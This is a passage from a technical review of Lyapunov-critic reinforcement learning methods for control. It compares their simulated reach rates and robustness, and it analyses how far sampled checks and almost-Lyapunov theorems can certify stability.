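LAC converged in every run and had a clear advantage over SAC in training cost on three of the seven tasks. On the gene networks, SAC sometimes found no policy that could do the task, and on Minitaur both SAC and SPPO settled on worse policies than LAC. On the other four tasks, CartPole, HalfCheetah, FetchReach and Swimmer, SAC reached about the same cost as LAC at about the same speed.

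Han and colleagues then ran the policies for the two gene networks from 20 random starting states. Under LAC, every trajectory converged to the reference signal. Under SAC, the trajectories diverged in GRN and kept oscillating around the reference in CompGRN. The GRN divergence probably reflects failed training, because SAC tracked the same signal well once Han and colleagues removed the policies that did not converge. It is therefore not a clear example of a policy that scores well in training but is unstable.

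One stated aim of the experiments was to check whether the theorem's inequality holds for the trained policies. The supplement to *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control* gives no measured value of the inequality after training. Its only evidence on this point is the plots of λ falling to zero.

Later papers compare LAC with newer methods on a pendulum that a motor has to swing or lift upright. In Chang and Gao's sample trajectories, POLYC and LAC raised the pendulum without letting it fall, while SAC and PPO let it swing down through the bottom and up the other side. The pendulum still ended upright, so the trajectories differ in path but not in whether the system converged. Gill and Constantiescu note that the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly from every start, so even a stable controller sometimes has to swing it.

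Gill and Constantiescu trained five algorithms on this task with ten seeds each. Within 100,000 training steps, LSAC reached the highest reward and converged in the fewest steps. In their plot of one trajectory per algorithm, LSAC held the pendulum closest to upright, and POLYC held it nearly as close but with more jitter. SAC and LAC held it steady but further from upright. If LAC's offset persists, the cost does not tend to zero, and the policy is not stable in mean cost.

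Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They trained MSACL and four baselines with five seeds on each of six tasks, and picked each algorithm's best policy by reward. They ran each of these policies for about 1,000 steps from each of 100 fixed starting states, and recorded how often and how quickly the state came within a given distance of the target. The tasks are a two-variable oscillator (VanderPol), a harder version of the pendulum, a ducted fan that moves in a plane, a two-link robot arm, and a car and a quadrotor that each follow a path.

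The table gives the share of starts from which the state came within 0.01 of the target, with the mean number of steps to get there in brackets.

| Task | MSACL | LAC | POLYC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanderPol | 100% (59.0) | 100% (168.6) | 100% (66.4) | 100% (67.6) | 100% (110.8) |
| Pendulum | 98% (42.5) | 78% (111.6) | 69% (45.4) | 74% (41.6) | 0% |
| Ducted fan | 100% (68.9) | 100% (102.0) | 100% (130.5) | 95% (88.6) | 94% (113.4) |
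| Two-link arm | 100% (41.5) | 100% (92.6) | 60% (40.2) | 67% (36.9) | 48% (46.9) |
| Car | 99% (96.4) | 17% (221.1) | 90% (81.8) | 85% (193.3) | 85% (102.7) |
| Quadrotor | 100% (49.7) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MSACL has the highest reach rate, or ties for it, on every task. The mean times include only trajectories that reached the target, so SAC's mean of 36.9 steps on the robot arm excludes the third of the starts from which it failed. On every task except the quadrotor, each algorithm's reach rate is the same at a distance of 0.2 as at 0.01, so the trajectories that failed to come within 0.01 of the target did not come within 0.2 either. MSACL's policy failed in this way from two of the 100 pendulum starts.

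On VanderPol, LAC is slow mostly near the target. It took 73.1 steps to come within 0.2 of the target, while MSACL took 57.6, but it then needed another 95.5 steps to come within 0.01, while MSACL needed only 1.4. Zhang and colleagues trained LAC on a quadratic cost, which is 100 times smaller at a distance of 0.1 than at 1, whereas they trained the other algorithms on a reward that includes a bonus for staying very close to the target. The bonus is not the whole explanation, since PPO also received it and still needed 45.2 steps to get from 0.2 to 0.01.

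### Disturbances and altered systems

Han and colleagues changed the systems after training and compared how well the policies performed, because a controller that works only in the exact simulation it trained on is of little practical use. They first removed the SAC policies that had not converged. This favours SAC by leaving only its better policies, and it means that failed training cannot explain the remaining differences.

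The experiments varied the pole length in CartPole. In GRN, they varied the strength of the genes' promoters and the rate at which a repressing protein detaches from a gene, and added random noise. LAC's policies kept working in every plotted case. SAC's policies worked in the original systems but failed in all the altered ones.

In another test, Han and colleagues disturbed the systems at regular intervals and ran 100 trials for each size of disturbance. The pushes on the cart ranged from 80 to 150 newtons, four to seven and a half times the largest force the policy can apply. The pole fell less often under LAC than under SAC or LQR. LAC also had clearly lower costs than SAC in GRN, Swimmer and Minitaur. In HalfCheetah, LAC was more reliable than SAC only under the larger disturbances, and in FetchReach both withstood every disturbance. SPPO withstood almost no disturbance.

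Staa suggests that FetchReach showed no difference because the simulated arm already has a conventional position controller that corrects disturbances, which leaves little for the learned policy to do.

Han and colleagues also tested the GRN policies, which were trained to follow a sine wave with a period of 200, on sine waves with periods of 150 and 400 and on constant levels of 8 and 16. Over ten trials per signal, LAC followed every signal closely. SAC could not follow some signals, such as the wave with a period of 150.

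Chang and Gao ran a similar test with a simulated car. All the algorithms learned to follow the training path, but Chang and Gao report that POLYC also generalised well to a path it had not seen. They illustrate this with plots of the drives and give no tracking errors.

Zhang and colleagues changed masses and lengths in their systems and added noise. They report that every plotted trajectory still came close to the target. MSACL's car policy, trained only on straight lines, followed a circle and a sine wave with a position error that settled below 0.1. The quadrotor policy, trained on a horizontal helix, followed a vertical helix and a looping curve with an error of about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues did not run the baselines in these tests, so the results do not show whether the Lyapunov critic helped. They add that performance gets worse under extreme disturbances and far from the training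 conditions.

The 2020 theorem applies to a system whose dynamics do not change, so it does not predict any of these robustness results. The results are still the best practical argument for LAC, because SAC did as well as LAC in ordinary training on several of the tasks where SAC was later less robust.

### Robustness and the critic's horizon

Han and colleagues trained CartPole policies with different critic targets, using cost sums over N = 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps and the infinite-horizon discounted value function. All the policies converged quickly and reached similar costs. Han and colleagues then hit the cart once, at step 100, with a force of 80 to 150 newtons. The pole fell more often under policies trained with longer critic horizons.

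The form of the constraint suggests an explanation, which Han and colleagues do not test. With an exact critic, the constraint requires the mean cost N + 1 steps ahead to be lower than the cost now, so the cost has to fall on average within six steps for N = 5 and within 21 steps for N = 20. A short horizon therefore requires faster correction, which is useful after a hard push but could be a disadvantage on a task where the system has to move away from the target first.

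All five versions used the same averaged condition and finished training with similar costs, but some recovered from a push better than others. Neither the condition nor the training cost is enough, then, to predict robustness. The main disturbance tests on CartPole used N = 5, the most robust of these settings.

### Conflicting results on the quadrotor

Three of the research groups used a quadrotor as their hardest test, and their results conflict.

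In Chang and Gao's quadrotor experiment, the state had 12 coordinates, and the policy set the speeds of the four rotors so that the quadrotor would follow a horizontal path. POLYC learned to track the path, while LAC did not learn a working controller.

Gill and Constantiescu used a different simulator and let the policy set the total thrust and three turning rates, because earlier research had found that this works better than controlling each motor. They trained LPPO, POLYC and PPO with ten seeds each. LPPO and POLYC reached similar rewards, and PPO's were slightly lower. LPPO converged faster than POLYC. In a sample flight, LPPO followed the path most accurately, while POLYC was also accurate until the very end and PPO had larger errors.

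Gill and Constantiescu left SAC and LAC out of the quadrotor experiment, saying that Chang and Gao had shown that both fail on quadrotors. Chang and Gao report such a failure only for LAC, and on a quadrotor with different inputs. Gill and Constantiescu did not test LSAC on the quadrotor either. LPPO trains its critic on fresh data, so their only test of a Lyapunov critic that learns from old data is on the pendulum.

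In Zhang and colleagues' version, the quadrotor follows a helix. POLYC and PPO never came within 0.2 of the target, although both could track a path in Gill and Constantiescu's simulation. LAC came within 0.2 of the target from all 100 starts, after 472 steps on average, but never came within 0.1. LAC therefore got closer than POLYC, whereas Chang and Gao found the reverse.

The three groups used different control inputs, paths, rewards and settings, any of which could have changed the ranking. A baseline that fails in one of these tests may have had unsuitable settings, so the failure is weak evidence against the method itself.

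With MSACL, the quadrotor came within 0.01 of its path from every start, after 49.7 steps on average, but it stayed that close for only about 620 of the remaining 951 steps. It stayed within 0.05 for the rest of the run.

### A reimplementation of LAC

Staa planned to test LAC on a simulated robot arm whose policy controls the joint torques directly, without a lower-level position controller. Staa never ran that experiment because computing power was short and differences between Han and colleagues' paper and their code took up much of the time. The thesis became a reproduction study instead. Wei Pan, one of LAC's developers, was Staa's first supervisor, so the study is not fully independent.

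Staa rewrote LAC and SAC in another software library and recreated CartPole, FetchReach and both gene networks. Both algorithms were first tested on CartPole, with ten seeds and a million steps each, and controlled the system as well as expected. LAC did so even though λ did not fall to zero with the published margin, α₃ = 1.0, so a policy can control these simulations well without satisfying the stability condition.

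Staa then trained LAC with five seeds for each of 15 values of α₃ between 0.1 and 1.5, a total of 75 runs per task. A larger α₃ improved performance and stability but lengthened training. Staa concludes that Han and colleagues' findings are reproducible, with small differences, and that LAC can be more stable and robust than SAC. Network size, training length and the critic's horizon also strongly affected the results.

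This supports LAC's record as a training method, but it is weaker evidence for a stability guarantee because Staa, like Han and colleagues, assessed the stability condition through λ.

### Separating the Lyapunov term from other changes

An experiment can show whether a Lyapunov term improves a controller only if it adds that term and changes nothing else. LAC differs from SAC in several other ways. Its critic is a sum of squares, often with a short horizon, and its policy is trained to find any solution that meets the constraints rather than the one with the highest reward. The horizon alone affects how often the pole falls, so part of LAC's lead over SAC in CartPole may come from its five-step sum of costs. The short sum cannot explain LAC's lead in Swimmer and Minitaur, where its critic was a discounted value function.

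A direct test would keep LAC's critic and cost but hold λ constant. The policy would then reduce the predicted cost whether or not the decrease condition holds. Han and colleagues do not report this test.

The comparison of POLYC with PPO is cleaner, because POLYC is PPO with a Lyapunov critic and a penalty for any rise in that critic's value. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a third method and tested both, so they had no reason to favour POLYC over PPO. POLYC's reach rate was at least as high as PPO's on all six tasks, with the largest difference on the pendulum (69 per cent against zero). POLYC reached the target sooner than PPO on VanderPol but later on the ducted fan. This is fairly good evidence that the Lyapunov penalty helps PPO, although the results cover only the best of five policies for each algorithm.

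Gill and Constantiescu similarly found that LSAC outperformed SAC on the pendulum and LPPO outperformed PPO on the quadrotor. They tuned two extra settings by hand, the minimum rate of decrease and the weight of the penalty, and have not studied how sensitive the results are to them.

Chang and Gao also tested POLYC on Walker and Hopper, legged robots that earn reward for moving forward as fast as possible. The Lyapunov critic served a separate goal, which was to keep the joints near an upright posture. Over five seeds, POLYC usually learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC. All three earned high rewards, but Chang and Gao judged that POLYC's robots had a better posture and gait. They could not test LAC on these tasks because it has no separate reward and needs a cost that measures distance from a target.

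Zhang and colleagues treat SAC as the version of MSACL without a Lyapunov term, but MSACL also differs from SAC by training on sequences of n transitions. At n = 20, a batch of 256 sequences contains 5,120 transitions, while SAC's batch contains 256. MSACL also trains its ordinary critic on all 5,120, so it could learn faster than SAC even without the Lyapunov term.

The experiments also train MSACL with different values of n. At n = 1 the sums that contain the Lyapunov function are empty, so the policy should learn much as it does in SAC. On the pendulum, the reach rate rises from 77 per cent at n = 1 to 98 per cent at n = 5. Raising n from 1 to 5 both adds the Lyapunov term and multiplies the data per batch by five, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributes. On the robot arm, the reach rate stays between 60 and 71 per cent up to n = 15, then rises to 100 per cent at n = 20.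 The Lyapunov term is present from n = 2 onwards, so its presence alone does not produce the improvement.

In the same experiment, MSACL with n = 1 has a reach rate of 64 per cent on the car task, while SAC has 85 per cent. If the two are nearly the same algorithm, this 21-point gap comes from random variation between training runs or small differences in the code. MSACL's lead over LAC on the pendulum is about the same size, at 20 points, so it could have the same causes.

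Tuning also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend n = 20 for general use, but their main results for the ducted fan and the car are identical to those for n = 10. With n = 20, the reach rate for the ducted fan falls to 95 per cent and the mean time to the target rises to 127 steps, which is worse than LAC's 100 per cent and 102 steps. They list one set of baseline settings for all tasks and give no value of α₃ for LAC, although Staa found that this setting has a large effect.

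An even more useful control would replace the learned Lyapunov function with the squared distance from the target. MSACL's training already pushes its function to lie between one and two times that quantity. If a penalty on increases in the squared distance worked as well, the benefit would come from rewarding progress towards the target, and the learned function would add nothing. None of these papers reports this comparison.

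### What a number of trials can show

If a policy fails from a fraction p of the starting states that a test might draw, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.03. So after 100 successes in 100 trials, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails from at most about 3 per cent of those starting states.

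Twenty successes in 20 trials, as in LAC's gene-network tests, give a one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 14 per cent on a single policy's failure probability. With two failures in 100 trials, as for MSACL on the pendulum, the bound is about 6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

These figures are valid only if the starts were random and nobody used them to choose the policy or its settings. Zhang and colleagues used the same starts for each test, which is acceptable if they drew them at random beforehand and did not choose n for each task by its results on those starts.

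The same calculation applies to training runs. LAC converged in ten out of ten runs on each task, so its rate of failed training on any one task could still be as high as 26 per cent. If five out of five runs had converged, the bound would be 45 per cent. Choosing the best of five policies hides failed runs. Even if only half of all training runs produced a good policy, the best of five would be good 97 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' reach rates therefore describe what each algorithm can achieve with several attempts, not what a single run is likely to produce.

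The bound also depends on how often the test draws each kind of start. Suppose a policy fails in a region that contains 1 per cent of the test's starts. A test with 100 trials will miss the region 37 per cent of the time. If the real system starts there in one case out of five, the policy will fail that often, even though it passed the test. The trials also give no information about states that the test never draws.

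A trial covers only a limited time, unlike a proof that L decreases throughout a region. Zhang and colleagues' trials end after about 1,000 steps, so a policy that reaches the target and drifts away later would still count as a success.

Simulated trials also cannot show how a controller performs under effects that the simulator leaves out, which may include friction or delays. Gill and Constantiescu list the lack of physical tests as a limitation of their work.

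## Checks of learned critics at sampled states

Besides testing controllers in simulation, two research groups (Chang and Gao, and Gill and Constantiescu) inspected the learned critics for pendulum controllers by marking the states where a critic failed to decrease. A pendulum's state is just its angle and angular velocity, so one plot can show the whole state space.

### Where the violations lie

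Chang and Gao spread points uniformly over the state space and estimated how fast the candidate function V changed at each one. They marked a point red if V failed to fall at a rate of at least aV, for some constant a > 0, and grey otherwise. They compared four candidates:

- POLYC's critic, under POLYC's policy. Inside one sublevel set there were only a few red points, near the centre.
- LAC's critic, under LAC's policy. The condition held over more of the state space, but there were more violations close to the target. The level sets were also larger, which made it harder to find one that trajectories never leave.
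- A function fitted to a policy that PPO had trained. It had many more violations, and Chang and Gao found no region that they could certify.
- A quadratic function from a linear model of the pendulum, under POLYC's policy. It also failed.

POLYC's critic did well and the quadratic failed under the same controller, so red points depend on both the function and the controller. A badly chosen function can rise even when the controller is stable. The red points for PPO therefore show that this function is not a certificate, but not that PPO's controller is unstable. Chang and Gao likewise suggest that a better Lyapunov function may exist for LAC's controller, because it stabilised the pendulum in every sampled trajectory.

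Gill and Constantiescu marked violations only at states that simulated trajectories visited. LSAC's critic had very few, while POLYC's and LAC's had many more. Neither paper gives a count.

Chang and Gao consider LAC's critic almost a Lyapunov function because its violations are sparse, whereas Gill and Constantiescu describe its violations as frequent. The choice of states may explain much of this difference. If a trajectory takes 50 steps to get near the target and stays there for another 150, three quarters of its points lie near the target, where Chang and Gao found most of LAC's violations. A uniform grid puts few points there. The critics also differed because each group trained its own policies.

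A controller that hovers near its target will produce red points with almost any critic, because the critic's value has zero average change in a steady state and some steps must therefore raise it. POLYC's pendulum jittered near upright, so some of its red points may reflect jitter and the length of the trajectory rather than a poor critic.

For MSACL, the method with the best reach rates in simulation, Zhang and colleagues plotted the critic's values and contours on all six tasks. The contours show the critic's shape, which the training penalties already push towards a bowl, but not whether the controller moves the state to lower critic values. No published plot shows where the critic decreases and where it fails to.

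Violations can be measured more precisely. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) trained a Lyapunov function for a simulated four-legged robot. A fixed, hand-tuned controller returned the robot to standing after a random push. They then ran 10,000 new trajectories and counted those in which the function broke the decrease condition at any of 199 steps. With 50,000 training trajectories, the 99 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of violating trajectories had a median of 1.11 per cent over 30 trials.

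New trajectories matter because, as *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) notes, training on sampled violations can overfit and leave large violations elsewhere.

### The almost Lyapunov theorem

Every critic in these plots violates the decrease condition somewhere, so Lyapunov's theorem does not apply to any of them. Both papers instead use a theorem that allows small violations. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2020) proved it for continuous-time systems in *Almost Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems*.

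Let f(x) be the velocity of the state at x, and let V̇(x) be the rate at which V changes there. The theorem concerns a region D where c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. Since c₁ is above zero, D leaves out an area around the target. The violating set Ω contains the states in D where V̇ ≥ −aV, so it includes states where V falls too slowly as well as states where it rises. Apart from smoothness, the theorem assumes that

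- f(x) is not zero anywhere in D, so the system never comes to rest there;
- V̇ is below ac₁ everywhere in D, which limits how fast V can rise;
- each connected piece of Ω has a volume of at most ε, where ε is below a threshold ε̄.

If the state has n coordinates, there are then constants g and h such that every trajectory starting in D with

V(x₀) < c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε

keeps V at or below c₂ forever. After some finite time, V also stays at or below c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε.

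The trajectory therefore ends up near the target but may not converge to it. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to the target in a second theorem, which requires the violating pieces to shrink towards zero volume as they get closer to the target.

The theorem limits the size of each region where violations occur, not the number of regions, although Gill and Constantiescu describe the conditions as certifying stability when there are a small number of bounded violations near the equilibrium. Violations near the equilibrium are acceptable only if they lie inside the excluded area, which weakens the conclusion, or are small enough for the second theorem.

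Chang and Gao also misstate the theorem. They call the region B and require V to fall fast enough on Ω \ B, the part of the violating set Ω outside B. Since Ω lies inside B, there are no such states. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018), the preprint of the same work, states the condition for D \ Ω, the part of the region outside Ω. Taken literally, Chang and Gao's version would certify even a system that never moves, because one could choose an empty Ω and a large a. This is probably a slip, since the plots use the right condition.

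The restatement also omits the assumption that f is never zero in the region. This omission matters more, because a system can come to rest in even a very small piece of the region where the condition is violated. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron also leave out the assumption, summarising the theorem as saying that violations do not affect stability if each such piece is small enough.

### Why small violations can be harmless

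The proof depends on a limit to how quickly V̇ can vary from state to state. A function is Lipschitz with constant α if its values at two states differ by at most α times the distance between them. Suppose V̇ has this property and V̇ ≥ 0 at some state x. At any state y within a distance of ac₁/α,

V̇(y) ≥ −α × ac₁/α = −ac₁ ≥ −aV(y),

so y also belongs to the violating set. A state where V rises therefore has a whole ball of violating states around it (or the part of the ball that lies in D).

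As the system moves through such states, the ball sweeps out a tube inside one piece of Ω. The tube's volume is roughly its cross-section times its length and cannot exceed the volume of the piece, so a small piece allows only a short tube. Because the system never moves slower than some minimum speed, it soon leaves, and V falls by more on the way in and out than it rises in between. Liu and colleagues also show that the trajectory cannot curl up and sweep the same volume repeatedly, because the minimum speed and the Lipschitz constant of f limit how sharply it can bend.

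Without a Lipschitz bound, the states that violate the decrease condition could form a thin tube around a long trajectory. V could then rise along the whole trajectory even if the tube's volume were arbitrarily small.

The constant α can be computed as

α = M₁L₁ + M₂L̄₀,

where L̄₀ is the system's highest speed in D, L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of f, M₁ is the steepest slope of V, and M₂ is the Lipschitz constant of V's gradient. The threshold ε̄ also depends on the lowest speed and on the fastest rise in V.

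Liu and colleagues work through a system with two coordinates that spirals in towards the origin. V is the squared distance from the origin, and D contains the states at distances between 0.7 and 1. V̇ equals −2V everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.01, where the motion is disturbed and V rises near the centre. The lowest speed is 1.4, L₁ is about 91 and α is about 186. The threshold comes to an area of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴, and the disc's area is 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, so the theorem applies. (They report 3.95 × 10⁻⁴, the larger of two limits, although their definition takes the smaller. The constant a must also be slightly below 2, or all of D would count as violating.)

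The same numbers show why the system must not come to rest in D. A rest point has V̇ = 0, so it needs a violating disc of radius ac₁/α, which is about 0.0053. The disc's area is 0.87 × 10⁻⁴, well below the threshold. A violation could therefore satisfy the size condition and still keep the state at rest forever.

### What a sampled test of the theorem would need

Liu and colleagues point out that random sampling can bound the share of the region that violates the condition. If all the constants are known, this bound can be combined with their theorem. In the spiral example, the threshold for the violating set is about 0.024 per cent of D. An experimenter who tested about 12,400 random states and found no violation could be 95 per cent confident that the violating set was below this threshold. The theorem would then cover every trajectory from the stated starting states, provided its other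 assumptions held.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of coordinates, n, because the threshold is proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is the radius of the tube. In the example, γ is about 0.002. With the same constants and 12 coordinates, the threshold would be below 10⁻³⁰, and the test would need more than 10³⁰ samples. Liu and colleagues call their threshold rather conservative, so a sharper theorem would need fewer samples, but it would have to reduce the number by many orders of magnitude to make the test practical.

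Chang and Gao report validating the almost Lyapunov conditions for a quadrotor with 12 coordinates, inside a level set that they plot. A flat plot can show only a slice of a 12-dimensional space. Chang and Gao also report validating the conditions for POLYC's critic on the car task, which has four coordinates, and say that LAC's critic gave no region of attraction on that task.

They propose dividing the state space into small cells, choosing the cell size from the Lipschitz constant of V̇, and testing the centre of each cell. This is a sound way to find the violating set if the constant is known and each test leaves enough margin. But they do not report the Lipschitz constant, the cell size, the threshold, or the values of a, c₁ and c₂, and they do not measure the red areas. Without these numbers, a grey point establishes a decrease only at that point.

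Gill and Constantiescu do not compute the constants either. They say that LSAC would have the largest region of attraction if the almost Lyapunov conditions "were to be validated". The constants would be hard to obtain because L₁ and the two speeds depend on dynamics that a model-free learner does not model. Some critics also lack a finite M₂. For example, the ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues use in their comparison are piecewise linear, so the gradient jumps from one piece to the next.

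### A trap between the samples

Extending the earlier example of a controller that fails in a narrow interval shows how many starting states a small violation can affect. Let the state x lie between 0 and 1, with L = x² and x′ = 0.8x, except that x′ = x when x is between 0.50 and 0.51. The system stays forever at any state in this interval, which makes up 1 per cent of the region.

For uniformly distributed states, the mean change in L is about −0.119, compared with −0.12 without the trap, so the trap would hardly affect an averaged condition. If an experimenter checks the decrease at 100 random states, the chance that none of them lies in the trap is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 300 states, it is still 5 per cent.

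Some states above the trap also enter it. States between 0.625 and 0.6375 do so after one step, those between about 0.781 and 0.797 after two, and those between about 0.977 and 0.996 after three. Together with the trap, these intervals contain about 5.8 per cent of the starting states, and none of those starts reaches zero.

The share of violating states can fall while the share of failing starts rises. If the same system runs on the region from 0 to 10, only 0.1 per cent of the states are in the trap, but about 8.7 per cent of starts end up there. A plot could therefore show a single red point even though the controller fails from one start in twelve.

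Running the system from random starts finds this trap more reliably than checking single steps. On the original region, the chance that 100 trajectories all avoid it is only about 0.3 per cent. But L does not rise in the trap, so a plot that marks only rises in L would show no violation, and the experimenter has to notice that the state has stopped moving.

The Lyapunov risk that POLYC minimises also fails to detect the trap. It penalises increases in L but not a constant L, so for L = x² the risk is exactly zero at every state of this system, including those in the trap. Zero risk at infinitely many samples would therefore not prove that the system converges from every starting state. The check that Gill and Constantiescu propose after training, with μ = 0, would pass this system too. The margin in Chang and Gao's plots would reveal the trap if one of their points fell inside it.

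For a system that moves in steps, excluding rest points does not prevent the state from cycling forever. Suppose the region runs from −1 to 1 and x′ = −x whenever |x| is between 0.50 and 0.51. A state that starts in one of these two short intervals jumps between them forever, and L never changes. Steep ramps at the edges of the intervals would make the map continuous without creating a rest point. The almost Lyapunov theorem avoids this case because a continuous trajectory would have to cross the states in between, where V falls. The theorem's proof uses the tube that a continuous trajectory sweeps out. A jumping state sweeps out no such tube, so the proof does not carry over directly to the sampled transitions of reinforcement learning.

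### How a Lipschitz bound rules out the trap

Let d(x) = L(x′) − L(x), and suppose d is known to be Lipschitz with constant K. If d = −m < 0 at a sampled state, that one sample establishes that L decreases from every state less than m/K away.

For x′ = 0.8x, the change d at x = 0.5 is −0.09. If K = 1, L must decrease everywhere between 0.41 and 0.59, so this one sample rules out a trap at 0.505. In the system with the trap, d jumps from −0.09 to zero at 0.50, so no finite K is correct. A smoother trap, with a single rest point at 0.505 and the usual decrease at 0.50 and 0.51, would need a K of about 19, and a smaller trap would need a larger K.

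The bound must come from knowledge of the system, the policy and the critic. Estimating K from the steepest change between samples would not work, because samples that miss the trap also miss the steep change at its edges.

Samples must be closer together near the target because L decreases less there. At x = 0.01, L falls by only 0.000036, so with K = 1 a sample covers the states within 0.000036 of it. No finite number of samples can cover every state down to zero, so the check has to stop at some distance from the target.

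Boffi and colleagues prove a result with the same limitation. They start from a bound on the share of starting states whose trajectories violate the decrease condition, and derive a slightly weaker decrease at every state except in a ball around the target and near the edge of the region. Their theorem assumes bounds on the gradients of V and V̇, as well as incremental stability, which means that trajectories starting close together stay close together. The trap violates incremental stability, because a trajectory starting at 0.499 goes to zero while one starting at 0.501 never moves.

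The number of trajectories their theorem requires grows as 1/ζ²ᵖ, where ζ is the radius of the ball and p is the number of coordinates. Halving the radius takes 16 times as many trajectories with two coordinates, and about 17 million times as many with 12. Boffi and colleagues call this exponential growth in p "unavoidable without assuming more structure".

### What the developers claim and concede

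Chang and Gao make the strongest claims based on plots. They say that the sublevel set in POLYC's pendulum plot is forward invariant and attracts trajectories, and that the corresponding set for the quadrotor certifies the stable behaviour in their sample flight. They accept that samples alone cannot certify a true Lyapunov function, so these claims depend on the almost Lyapunov conditions. That step is incomplete because the constants are missing. In their conclusion, they list better validation of the conditions as future work.

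Gill and Constantiescu say in their abstract that their method gives SAC and PPO a "data efficient stability certificate". They did not validate the almost Lyapunov conditions, and their own argument rules out their other route to a certificate, a training loss that converges to zero. They plot this loss on a normalised scale, so the plot does not show how close to zero it came.

Their limitations section is much more cautious. They write that the work "currently lacks theoretical support", that stability guarantees remain to be developed, and that they have not analysed the bias from training the critic on data from earlier policies.

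Zhang and colleagues use the term "Lyapunov certificates" in their title, but in the conclusion they call the learned functions "empirical approximations" that lack strict formal guarantees. They plan to add formal verification and to use Lyapunov functions of a fixed analytical form.

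## Guarantees that add a backup controller or an error bound to the samples

Sampled transitions alone cannot rule out a small region between the samples where the system gets stuck, so a guarantee needs further knowledge of the system, such as a controller already known to stabilise it or a bound on the error in the estimated decrease at every state. A method can still use its learned critic and observed transitions, but most of the proof then depends on that controller or bound.

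### A backup controller

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, start with a controller π₀ that already brings the system to its goal. Like LAC, CALF learns a critic Q(s, a) of state and action, but it tests a decrease condition at every step while the system is running.

At each new state s, the agent picks the action a with the lowest critic value. It then searches for new critic weights that satisfy

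Q(s, a) ≤ Q† − ν,

C₁‖s‖² ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ C₂‖s‖²,

where Q† is the critic's value at the last successful update and ν is a fixed positive number. Among the weights that qualify, the agent chooses those that best predict the costs in its data. It then takes action a and stores the new critic value as Q†. If the search finds no such weights, the agent keeps the old weights and the old Q†, and π₀ chooses the action. A failed search can therefore make the controller less efficient but not unsafe. None of these steps uses a model of the system.

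The theorem guarantees that if π₀ brings the distance to the goal to zero from every starting state, so does CALF. If π₀ also converges uniformly and limits how far the state strays on the way, CALF inherits those properties. The theorem assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that the set of possible actions is closed and bounded. The guarantee holds in every learning episode, including those in which the critic is still poor. LAC, POLYC, LSAC and MSACL have no comparable guarantee during training.

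The proof bounds the number of successful updates. Q† cannot be negative, and each success lowers it by at least ν, so at most Q₀/ν updates can succeed, where Q₀ is the initial value of Q†. (The paper's formula gives one fewer, which does not affect the argument.) With Q₀ = 2 and ν = 0.1, the agent takes at most 20 learned actions. After the last one, π₀ takes control permanently and brings the system to the goal from whatever state the learned actions left it in.

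Limiting the number of switches is essential, because switching freely between two controllers that are each stable on their own can make the state diverge. The earlier system, x′ = 0.5x + 100y and y′ = 0.5y, converges to zero, and so does the same system with x and y exchanged. But alternating between them takes (0, 1) to (100, 0.5) and then to (50, 10,000.25).

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) applies the same approach to a separate base policy, which acts mainly when its critic's value has improved by a fixed amount. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to random systems and bounds the expected distance from the goal during each run of fallback actions.

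### What the critic contributes

A simple counter that let the learner choose any 20 actions and then switched permanently to π₀ would give the same basic convergence result. The system would still reach its goal, however bad those actions were. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) relies on a supporting policy to guarantee goal reaching because learned critics and policies cannot do so in practice.

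Q† can decrease even if the learned actions bring the state no closer to the goal, because the two values being compared come from different weights. Suppose the critic is θx², with θ between 1 and 2, and the learned actions keep the state at x = 1. Starting from θ = 2 with ν = 0.1, the agent can lower θ ten times and satisfy both constraints each time. An eleventh update would need θ = 0.9, which violates the lower bound, so π₀ takes over.

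For the same reason, Q† is not a Lyapunov function in the usual sense. Osinenko and colleagues call it a multi-step Lyapunov function, meaning that it falls at least once in every stretch of a certain length. But by their proof, Q† stops changing after the last successful update, when the state may still be far from the goal.

The bounds on the critic contribute to the guarantee by limiting how far from zero a learned action can start, which a counter would not do. A successful update requires C₁‖s‖² to be at most Q₀, which is at most C₂‖s₀‖². If C₂ is four times C₁, learned actions can therefore start only from states at most twice as far from zero as the initial state s₀.

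The critic also serves to lower the cost, and Osinenko and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot had 30 seconds to get from a fixed starting pose to within 0.2 metres of the origin. A patch near the direct route added cost and slowed the robot to 1 centimetre per second, and π₀ did not account for it. Osinenko and colleagues compared CALF with π₀ alone, with two controllers that plan ahead using a model, and with SARSA-m, a similar learner that has no backup and checks the constraints without enforcing them.

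Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target. It had a lower cost than π₀ and learned better than SARSA-m, which reached the target in only some of its runs. In CALF's best episodes, the robot always drove round the patch. CALF did better than the planner that looked 10 steps ahead, but the planner that looked 15 steps ahead had the lowest cost.

The detour must come from learning, because π₀ does not avoid the patch. It is less clear what produced the perfect arrival record, because the theorem guarantees only that the system arrives eventually, not within 30 seconds, and Osinenko and colleagues do not report how many of the actions came from π₀. Comparing CALF with a learner that has the same backup but uses a simple counter would show whether the critic's constraints improve on a plain limit.

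### The 2020 method

Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, used a known stabilising policy in a different way. They assume a known function V that some available input can always decrease, a model that predicts the next state, and a critic flexible enough to reproduce V exactly. At each step the method chooses an action and critic weights together, subject to four constraints, the first three of which allow a small tolerance:

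- the new weights must not raise the critic's value at the present state;
- the critic's value at the predicted next state must be at least V;
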